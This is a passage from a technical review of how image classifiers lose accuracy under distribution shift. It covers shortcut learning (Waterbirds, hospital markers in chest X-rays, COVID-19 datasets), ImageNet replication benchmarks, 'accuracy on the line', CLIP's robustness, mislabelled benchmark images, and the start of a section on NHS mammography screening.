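Most datasets have no expert, such as a radiologist, to label subgroups. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, automated the labelling for 12 collections of ordinary photographs, including general objects, pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft and clothing. They defined 20 primary attributes, such as colour, material and shape, and over 300 secondary attributes, which are values of the primary ones, such as black or white.

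They used CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space so that a picture lies close to phrases describing it. For each secondary attribute, they wrote a phrase such as "The photo is Brown" and took the closest images in a very large photo collection as reference examples. They then tagged each new photograph 20 times, once for each primary attribute, each time giving it the secondary attribute of the closest reference example.

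Chen and colleagues then computed a Compositional Attribute Scarcity (CAS) score for each image. For each primary attribute, they ranked the values from most common (rank 1) to least common, then added up the ranks of the image's 20 tags. For example, with three attributes and invented ranks, a brown, medium-sized, furry dog might score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a white, tiny, furry dog 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. On ImageNet, the average score was 124.6, or an average rank of a little over 6 per attribute.

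Two standard networks became less accurate as the CAS score rose. The rarity of a single attribute's value predicted accuracy much less well. Accuracy was usually high and stable on images with common values, but it was not consistently low on images with rare values. Chen and colleagues suggest that a picture with a rare colour may be ordinary in every other way. This fits the limb X-rays, where the rare subgroup with metal hardware was the easiest to classify.

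The trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. In some published results, the overall accuracy is higher than the accuracy on every subset of the test set, which is impossible if the subsets together make up the whole. The score is also crude because it treats the second most common value the same whether it occurs in 40% of images or 1%, and an attribute with many possible values can add more to the total than one with three. A model generated the tags, so some are presumably wrong. Photographs that are hard for CLIP to describe may also be hard for the networks to classify, which would produce part of the trend even if rarity had no effect.

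A controlled experiment avoids this problem. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, with only 2% of the positive training images taken from the side. In other runs they made medical devices a shortcut, or flipped 30% of the labels on the positive images taken from the front or back. In each case they produced classifiers at least 10 points less accurate on the affected group. They discarded runs with a smaller gap, so the experiment shows that each cause can produce such a gap, but not how often it does.

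There is less evidence about hidden attributes outside medicine and everyday photography. The 12 datasets of Chen and colleagues include no satellite, camera-trap or factory images. However, Chen and colleagues cite work on industrial inspection in which researchers improved defect detection by generating extra images of particular defect types to balance the mix.

### How a background becomes a shortcut

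Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, to study shortcuts under controlled conditions (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

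Bayes' rule explains why a classifier would use the background. In the training images, water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds, so seeing water multiplies the odds that the bird is a waterbird by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If the bird is too blurred to identify, applying this factor gives the best prediction the training images can support. But if both kinds of bird are equally common on both backgrounds in deployment, the correct factor is 1, and a classifier that still applies 19 will make confident mistakes.

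In the test set, each kind of bird was split evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

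Another of their networks, stopped after one pass through the training images, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Guessing would score about 50% on a two-class task, so 6.7% suggests that the network had learned early to rely on the background, which led it to the wrong answer. (If the worst group was waterbirds on land, the network's preference for the larger class, landbirds, would also have contributed.) Longer training raised the worst group's score to 60.0%. By then the network had fitted all 56 exceptions in the training set, but what it learned from them generalised poorly to new images.

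The same thing happened with real photographs. Of 162,770 training portraits of celebrities, only 1,387 showed blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on these portraits to tell blond hair from dark. Its average accuracy on test images was 94.8%, but its accuracy was only 41.1% in the worst-performing group defined by hair colour and sex.

The mixture arithmetic applies to shortcuts too, if the two groups are the images where the shortcut misleads and all the others. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, apply it to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The predicted error in a new setting is

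error = error when the cue never misleads + reliance × share of images where it misleads

Reliance is the extra error that a misleading cue causes. To measure it for scene context, researchers erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked the model whether the object was there. They then subtracted the model's error when asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited photograph. The equation is exact only if the error rate within each group stays constant, as in the example with 0.96 and 0.70.

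Some models rely on unlabelled attributes more than others, so the best model can change with the share of images in which those attributes mislead. In a comparison on Waterbirds, each unit of shift towards misleading cues added 0.31 to one model's predicted error and 0.04 to another's, so the second model did better once the shift was large enough. Across 18 models, the ranking on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking on questions about objects that the scene suggested (rank correlation −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order). A model that resists one cue may still rely heavily on another. Reliance on scene context and reliance on misleading text had a rank correlation of −0.34, but there were too few data to rule out zero.

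### When the hospital predicts the disease

The backgrounds in Waterbirds are artificial, and the researchers chose the 95% figure themselves. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for shortcuts in real hospital data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH (1.2% labelled as pneumonia), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) and a network of hospitals in Indiana (1.0%).

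A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The 0.931 is misleading, because when tested on each source separately, the same network had an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

Mixing two populations with different prevalence affects the AUC, although prevalence within one population does not. In the combined test set, about three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares consist of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, so a classifier can rank these pairs correctly by identifying the hospital, without using the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, the AUC was 0.861.

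A network trained to identify the source hospital was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It used the metal marker that technicians place in the field of view to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To find out whether networks really exploit the difference, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall. Only the split of the pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. Three of the five show the pattern:

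| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from was not correlated with the disease, the network did about equally well everywhere. When the two were correlated, the internal score rose and the external score did not. Because the researchers controlled the correlation, this is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. How much the shortcut damaged performance in Indiana is less certain, since the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap. Some of the natural difference between the hospitals may also come from labelling, because the method used for Mount Sinai was more likely to mark a case as positive.

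### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

A shortcut is strongest when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built training sets this way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reproduced the practice in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by combining 408 COVID-19 images, taken from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, with the 112,120 NIH images, none of which showed COVID-19. They also assembled a seemingly better dataset, with both classes from the same region of Spain, though from different periods and only partly from the same hospitals.

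DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the mixed-source dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. For networks trained on the Spanish dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the mixed-source images. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about half of their apparent advantage over chance in the first case and about 60% in the second.

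Simpler networks did no better. The researchers also checked whether the gap arose because "COVID-19" meant different things in the two sources, since some patients test positive without any sign in the lungs. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and the gap remained.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to see what the networks relied on. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the predicted odds, because the positive images in training tended to show the shoulders there. The networks did pick up some real signs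 of disease in the lungs, but the researchers concluded that these signs accounted for a minority of performance.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) about equally well at the training hospital and elsewhere. If either attribute is associated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier can use it and pass the external test, but it would fail at a third hospital where the association is absent.

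Tests for particular shortcuts have a similar limit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one shortcut. Using them showed that sharpness and contrast gave away the label in COVIDx, a widely used open dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the Spanish collection that supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. The results are compatible because the detectors tested for sharpness and contrast, while DeGrave and colleagues' networks used markers and posture. DeGrave and colleagues had also combined the Spanish positives with negatives from a separate collection.

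Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out. If positives and negatives keep coming from different sources, source and label will still be perfectly correlated in a dataset ten times as large.

### Why class counts and recorded metadata miss the problem

Developers routinely check that their classes are balanced, but this check cannot detect a shortcut. Consider 1,000 photographs of pets:

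| | Indoors | Outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Dogs | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

There are as many cats as dogs and as many indoor as outdoor pictures, but a classifier that looked only at the setting would identify the animal correctly 95% of the time. The imbalance appears only in the combinations of animal and setting, which can't be counted unless someone has recorded the setting. Counting also quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added. Twenty attributes with two values each make over a million combinations, most of which would have no images.

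Metadata, the recorded information about each image, often lacks the attribute that matters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Metadata* that patient details, camera models and image quality may all be missing when a medical classifier is in use. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some differences in the image signal never enter clinical records. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency department ones with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

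Even with good metadata, comparing subgroups can miss the attribute that causes the largest accuracy gap. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to chest X-rays. They treated the presence of the lines as recorded and the presence of the tag as hidden. Each artefact appeared on up to 80% of the positive training images and as few as 20% of the negative ones. Comparing accuracy with and without the lines revealed a gap, but missed the much larger gap that the tags caused.

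An algorithm then sorted real, unaltered images into 15 subgroups by appearance and by the classifier's predictions. Accuracy was about 90% in most of the chest X-ray subgroups but below 60% in some. In a set of skin lesion images, the classifier was right on only 5% of a subgroup of 738. Splitting the images by recorded attributes such as age and sex had not revealed any of these subgroups.

A follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), used chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded factors, far more than usual. It cites a review in which fewer than 4% of the AI medical devices approved in the United States reported patients' race or ethnicity. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 subgroups the algorithm found, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined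 by the recorded factors.

The difference between these ranges partly reflects how the algorithm works. In the subgroup with an accuracy of 0.61, the classifier called almost every image positive, whether or not the heart was enlarged. The algorithm used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, so it can group together images that the classifier called positive. Any imperfect classifier could produce such a group, and the group's accuracy is the classifier's precision. The 0.61 subgroup was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the rest. Without it, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, not far below the 0.80 found using the records alone.

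Some subgroups could not be explained from the records. Two of them consisted mostly of X-rays taken from the side and had similar recorded profiles, but the classifier's accuracy was 0.91 on one and 0.85 on the other. Two others were both distinguished by tubes and other support devices, but the classifier found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The margin of error on the 39% figure is wide. Among the subgroups that could be explained, the strongest links were usually to how the X-ray was taken and to the devices in it, and patients' sex and ethnicity mattered less. One of the worst subgroups was distinguished by pacemakers. The original records did not include this attribute, and the researchers had added it from separate annotations covering only 200 test images.

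## How much accuracy is lost on benchmark tests of shift?

Researchers usually measure the accuracy lost to a shift by testing the same classifier on two sets of images, one that resembles its training images and one that differs from them, and subtracting the scores. On the best-known sets of photographs, the loss has ranged from about 3 to 45 percentage points. The loss depends on the kind of shift and on how the researchers chose the images for the second set, and wrong labels account for part of it.

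Most of these benchmarks build on ImageNet. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 photographs, which researchers use as the ordinary test set.

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested existing classifiers on a new test set, ImageNetV2, which they had tried to build without any shift from the original. They repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation set, taking candidate photographs from Flickr that were uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 candidates and picked the ones that showed a given class.

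An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it. The grids also contained some original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both the new and the original images. For each class, they then drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, which gave 10,000 images.

Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on a remake of the ImageNet test set. PNASNet, the best network on ImageNet at the time, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a similar remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, classifiers lost 3 to 15 points.

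One suspect was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had tuned models against the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, so the old scores might have been inflated. In that case the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Across all the models, the relation was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

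with both accuracies in per cent. Chance was not to blame either, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about one point.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. As a check, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only the rule for choosing images:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
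|---|---|---|
| Match the original validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, but the choice of rule still changed the average score by 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed since AlexNet.

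### How much of the drop was a selection effect?

The new images were harder than the old ones, even though the matching rule equalised their measured selection frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The Flickr candidates were mostly poorer than the images already in ImageNet, so a candidate that scored 75% was more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to have scored too high by chance.

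The same effect occurs with coins. If you flip each of many fair coins ten times and keep the few that land heads every time, their results so far will match those of two-headed coins, but they will still land tails about half the time on later flips.

Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If the candidates' frequencies follow Beta(α, β), those of ImageNet images follow Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers judge each image, then a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set follows the ImageNet curve and the rest follows the unfiltered candidates' curve. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched images follow the candidates' curve.

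Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency, the share of workers who said an image matched its label, was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although Recht and colleagues had measured it as slightly higher for ImageNetV2. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new measurements cut the average accuracy loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained even with 40 workers reduced it further, to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

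About two-thirds of the 11-point loss, the most cited in this literature, came from a tilt towards images that people find less clear. The loss is still real, because classifiers in use will meet unclear images too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) also cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the two test sets, so the images were harder mainly for the classifiers. But attributing all 11 points to a change in the data that people can't see overestimates its effect about threefold.

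### Damaged images and unusual poses

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, published in 2019, by applying noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet's validation images, at five strengths each. The labels stay the same, so this is covariate shift. The loss of accuracy can be very large, as it was for the pixelated and contrast-changed images in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment.

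Barbu, Mayo and colleagues varied the scene rather than the pixels in *ObjectNet*. Photographs on the web tend to show objects in typical places and positions. A chair, for example, usually stands upright on a floor. The researchers paid people to photograph objects at home with randomly assigned backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. The dataset contains 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on those 113 classes than on ImageNet, even though the objects were mostly centred and unobstructed.

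Some of that loss occurred because the photographs contain several objects while the classifier has to name only one. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, ran the networks on the isolated object and recovered about 10–15% of the reported loss, but still found a large drop in accuracy.

MetaShift tests the effect of background by using test backgrounds that don't appear in training. In the cat-and-dog version that *HSFM* (2026) describes, the training set has 611 images of cats on sofas and beds and 512 of dogs on benches and bikes, and the test set shows both animals with shelves. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every kind of test background also occurs in training.

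### New places, hospitals and years

WILDS, a collection of datasets first released in 2020, takes its shifts from real applications. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe three of its image tasks:

- **Wildlife:** naming the animal in camera-trap photographs, with test images from cameras absent from training. The cameras differ in angle, lighting and background.
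- **Satellite images:** classifying buildings and land use. Training images date from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.
- **Tissue slides:** finding breast cancer that has spread, with test slides from a hospital absent from training. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently.

Camelyon17, the tissue task, gave the most alarming result. Networks that were about 95% accurate on slides from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

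Wild-Time (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) isolates the effect of time by training on older data and testing on newer data. Its image tasks use American school yearbook portraits and satellite pictures. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested publicly available recognition systems on photographs of household items from homes around the world. The systems did worse on items from countries with low household incomes. Some objects, such as dish soap, looked different, and others appeared in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. GeoDE (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains new photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken on request by people in six world regions to avoid the geographic bias of web images. None of these collections includes factory inspection.

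### Accuracy on the line

A classifier's accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost exactly. Miller and colleagues tested how general this is with more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy before the shift against its accuracy after it. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line".

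The line is straightest when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce this. Give every image a difficulty, normally distributed in each test set with mean μ and variance σ². Give every classifier a skill s, and let Φ(s − τ) be its chance of labelling an image of difficulty τ correctly. Averaged over the test set, its accuracy is

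accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The skill is the same on both test sets, so it can be eliminated, leaving a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

u = √(σ_old² + 1) / √(σ_new² + 1)

v = (μ_old − μ_new) / √(σ_new² + 1)

If both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, then u is 1 and v is −0.35. A classifier with 76% accuracy before the shift has 64% after it, and one with 90% falls to 82%. The better classifier loses less, as happened on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues used this model to illustrate how such lines can arise, but nobody has shown that a single number can describe how difficult a real image is.

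The fit, R², is 1 when every point lies on the line. It varied a lot between shifts:

| Training data | Test after the shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A remake, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
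| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images changed its accuracy, but the model stayed on the line relating accuracy before and after the shift. Where such a line holds, developers can pick the classifier with the best ordinary test score and expect it to be the best after the shift. They can't predict the size of the loss from that score alone, because it also depends on where the line lies.

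### Effective robustness

The line also gives a fairer way of judging methods that are meant to make classifiers robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of a classifier that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate after the shift, but only because it started higher. They define effective robustness as

ρ = acc_after − β(acc_before)

where β is the accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same score before the shift. A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

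*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most techniques for improving robustness did not help on unmodified photographs, and gains on artificially damaged images carried over to them weakly or not at all. Training on larger and more varied collections did help, but the gains were small. On the natural shifts between datasets, the best models, including one trained on a billion Instagram photographs, scored about 1 to 2 percentage points above the accuracy expected from their results on the standard test set. Another model, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below its expected accuracy.

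A high value of ρ does not guarantee a useful classifier. Taori and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist adversarial attacks on sets of nearly identical video frames, counting a classifier as wrong if it failed on any frame of a set. On one collection, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their accuracy fell less because it was lower to begin with, and after the shift it was 8.5 points lower, on average, than that of the same networks without the special training.

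### Where the line breaks

For the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found no usable line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not help, and randomly altering the training images reduced the scatter but did not remove it. The scatter may arise because many patches come from the same slide or hospital, so a test set of thousands of patches contains far fewer independent cases. The comparison of blood-cell encoders described earlier also found no usable line when the scanner changed. Both are medical tasks with a change of laboratory or equipment, the setting where a reliable line would be most useful.

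Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original and shifted test sets, and Miller and colleagues tested an explanation. In their theory, each class is a cloud of points, and the relationship is linear if the shift stretches the cloud by the same factor in all directions. Ordinary pixel noise changes the cloud's shape because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated and the noise in them is not. When the researchers added noise with the same correlations as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

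Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the class, can be enough to make the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift negative. In that case, a developer who picked the classifier with the best test score would be picking one of the worst for deployment. Shortcuts can have the same effect, because a network that relies on them uses less of the image.

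Choosing images by their difficulty for a particular model also makes the relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among slightly stronger models. This jump results from how the images were selected, not from a threshold in model ability.

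### Did web-trained models see the test?

CLIP matches pictures with phrases and learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It can classify ImageNet photographs without any ImageNet training by picking the class name that fits best. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small, older CLIP model scored 55.3% on ImageNet and 49.4% on ImageNetV2. AlexNet scored 56.5% and 44.0%, and Recht and colleagues' formula predicts about 41% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 55.3% on ImageNet. CLIP was therefore some five to eight points above the line, more than any of the gains from extra data that Taori and colleagues reported for shifts between datasets.

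Varied data and language supervision may teach a model to generalise better. Alternatively, these tests may involve little shift for CLIP, because the web already contains sketches, blurred snapshots and odd poses. Miller and colleagues' theory allows for this second explanation, since it predicts that a model can rise above the line if its pretraining data carry information about the shift.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on shifted test sets because its training data contains similar images. In 2023 they removed the images most similar to the test sets from LAION, a public web collection, until the remaining ones were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's training images are. They then retrained CLIP on what was left. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of test images can't explain most of CLIP's advantage. In 2024 the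 same group went further and trained CLIP models on collections that lacked a whole style, such as drawings and other renditions. A significant part of the advantage disappeared.

These results are consistent because CLIP gains a lot from having seen sketches in training, but does not need to have seen a particular sketch of a strawberry to recognise it. This is encouraging for classifiers deployed in conditions that are common on the web, but gives little reason to expect the same benefit on images from a specialised industrial camera.

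Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar images, so they designed six distortions too strange to be common online, such as replacing the tiles of a picture with other pictures of similar colour, or bending it into vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models on 16 broad classes. Average accuracy was near or above 60% on the older corruptions, where scores bunched together, and much lower and more varied on the new ones. Among nine web-trained models, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on the new distortions, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks.

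They also showed the distorted images to 19 students for 2.5 seconds each. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people had usually done better in earlier comparisons. So web-scale models can handle some conditions they have rarely met. But the distortions are artificial, and Taori and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that success on them carries over to new cameras or hospitals.

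CLIP models also rely on shortcuts. CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset, groups photographs of each animal by whether the background is common or unusual. CLIP models do markedly worse on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet-trained networks are much less affected. The backgrounds were chosen because they caused the largest drops in a CLIP model's accuracy, so the comparison is biased against CLIP, just as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50. The results still show that training on web data replaces some background biases with others.

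### Current vision-language models

People now use vision-language models for many image tasks. The makers of these models seldom disclose the training data, so it is hard to say what counts as a shift for them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines shift by content. An image-and-object pair counts as shifted if the object has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form.

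The benchmark was built by scoring images against object names with several CLIP-type models. Pairs that all the models flagged as atypical became the hard set, and pairs that only some of them flagged became the easier set. A human check and random subsampling left about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard. Ten current vision-language models did notably worse on these than on ordinary images, although the objects belong to common categories. Because other models were used to select the questions, the results show that such models still have weak spots but not how often these would matter in a given use.

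In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, on several older benchmarks. On ObjectNet, the two models gave the same answer for 11,916 of 18,574 images, and 91% of those answers matched the label. This gives a rough accuracy of at least 58% for each model, compared with 25.9% for D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks. The same calculation gives at least 40% on ImageNet-A.

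The same study compared accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with accuracy on the 410 that show an object as a toy, drawing or other imitation. Vision-language models that answer in words lost 1 to 2 percentage points on the imitations, which could be due to chance with so few images. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet labels, lost 10 points. A smaller loss again did not mean higher accuracy, as GPT-5.4 classified 75.6% of the imitations correctly and EfficientNetV2 79.0%.

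### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

All these losses depend on the test labels, many of which are wrong. Volkov and colleagues used trained annotators to relabel ImageNet's whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a top network fine-tuned on ImageNet, stayed at 91%. For some models, the baseline accuracy used to calculate the loss is therefore off by several points. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) also reports that ImageNet's validation photographs differ systematically from its training photographs, so even the baseline includes a little shift.

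Volkov and colleagues used the agreement between GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 to estimate how many labels in the shifted sets are wrong. When the two models agreed on an ordinary ImageNet image, their answer was rarely wrong according to the corrected labels. If their shared answers contradicted a benchmark's labels more often than that, the researchers attributed this to errors in the labels.

| Benchmark | Images | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
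|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 30,000 | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet (classes shared with ImageNet) | 18,574 | 436 (2.3%) |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 293 (2.2%) |

These are minimums only if the two models make shared mistakes no more often on the shifted images than on ordinary ones. A shift could easily break that assumption, for instance if an unusual background misled both models in the same way.

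Benchmarks built from images that models get wrong can also include mislabelled images, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and collected the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% in the whole validation set. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, which is what a hard benchmark is meant to contain. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled.

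Wrong labels become more common as the filter gets stricter. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and 32% of those it took from ImageNet have no correct label. Human reviewers selected the final images for ImageNet-A, and a blind check found only about 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. OODBench also uses agreement among models to select its hard set, so its human check matters a great deal.

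Wrong labels seem to affect models' scores more than their rankings. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard using corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by about one percentage point, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

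## What has happened to classifiers in real use?

When a clinic or factory has no labels for new images, the first sign of trouble with a classifier is usually a crude one, such as a jump in the number of alarms, rather than a measured drop in accuracy. The best-documented cases come from breast cancer screening, where human readers look at the same images as the classifier and so provide a constant comparison.

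### Google's mammography system in the NHS

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) offers women aged 50 to 70 a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two people read each one, and a panel settles disagreements. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's mammography system could replace the second reader. A score above the system's operating threshold counts as a recommendation to recall the woman for further tests.

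Kelly and colleagues first ran the system on the past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, most of them from 2015 and 2016. It flagged 54.1% of the cancers, counting those found only in the following 39 months. The first human reader had flagged 43.7%. The system would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the reader.

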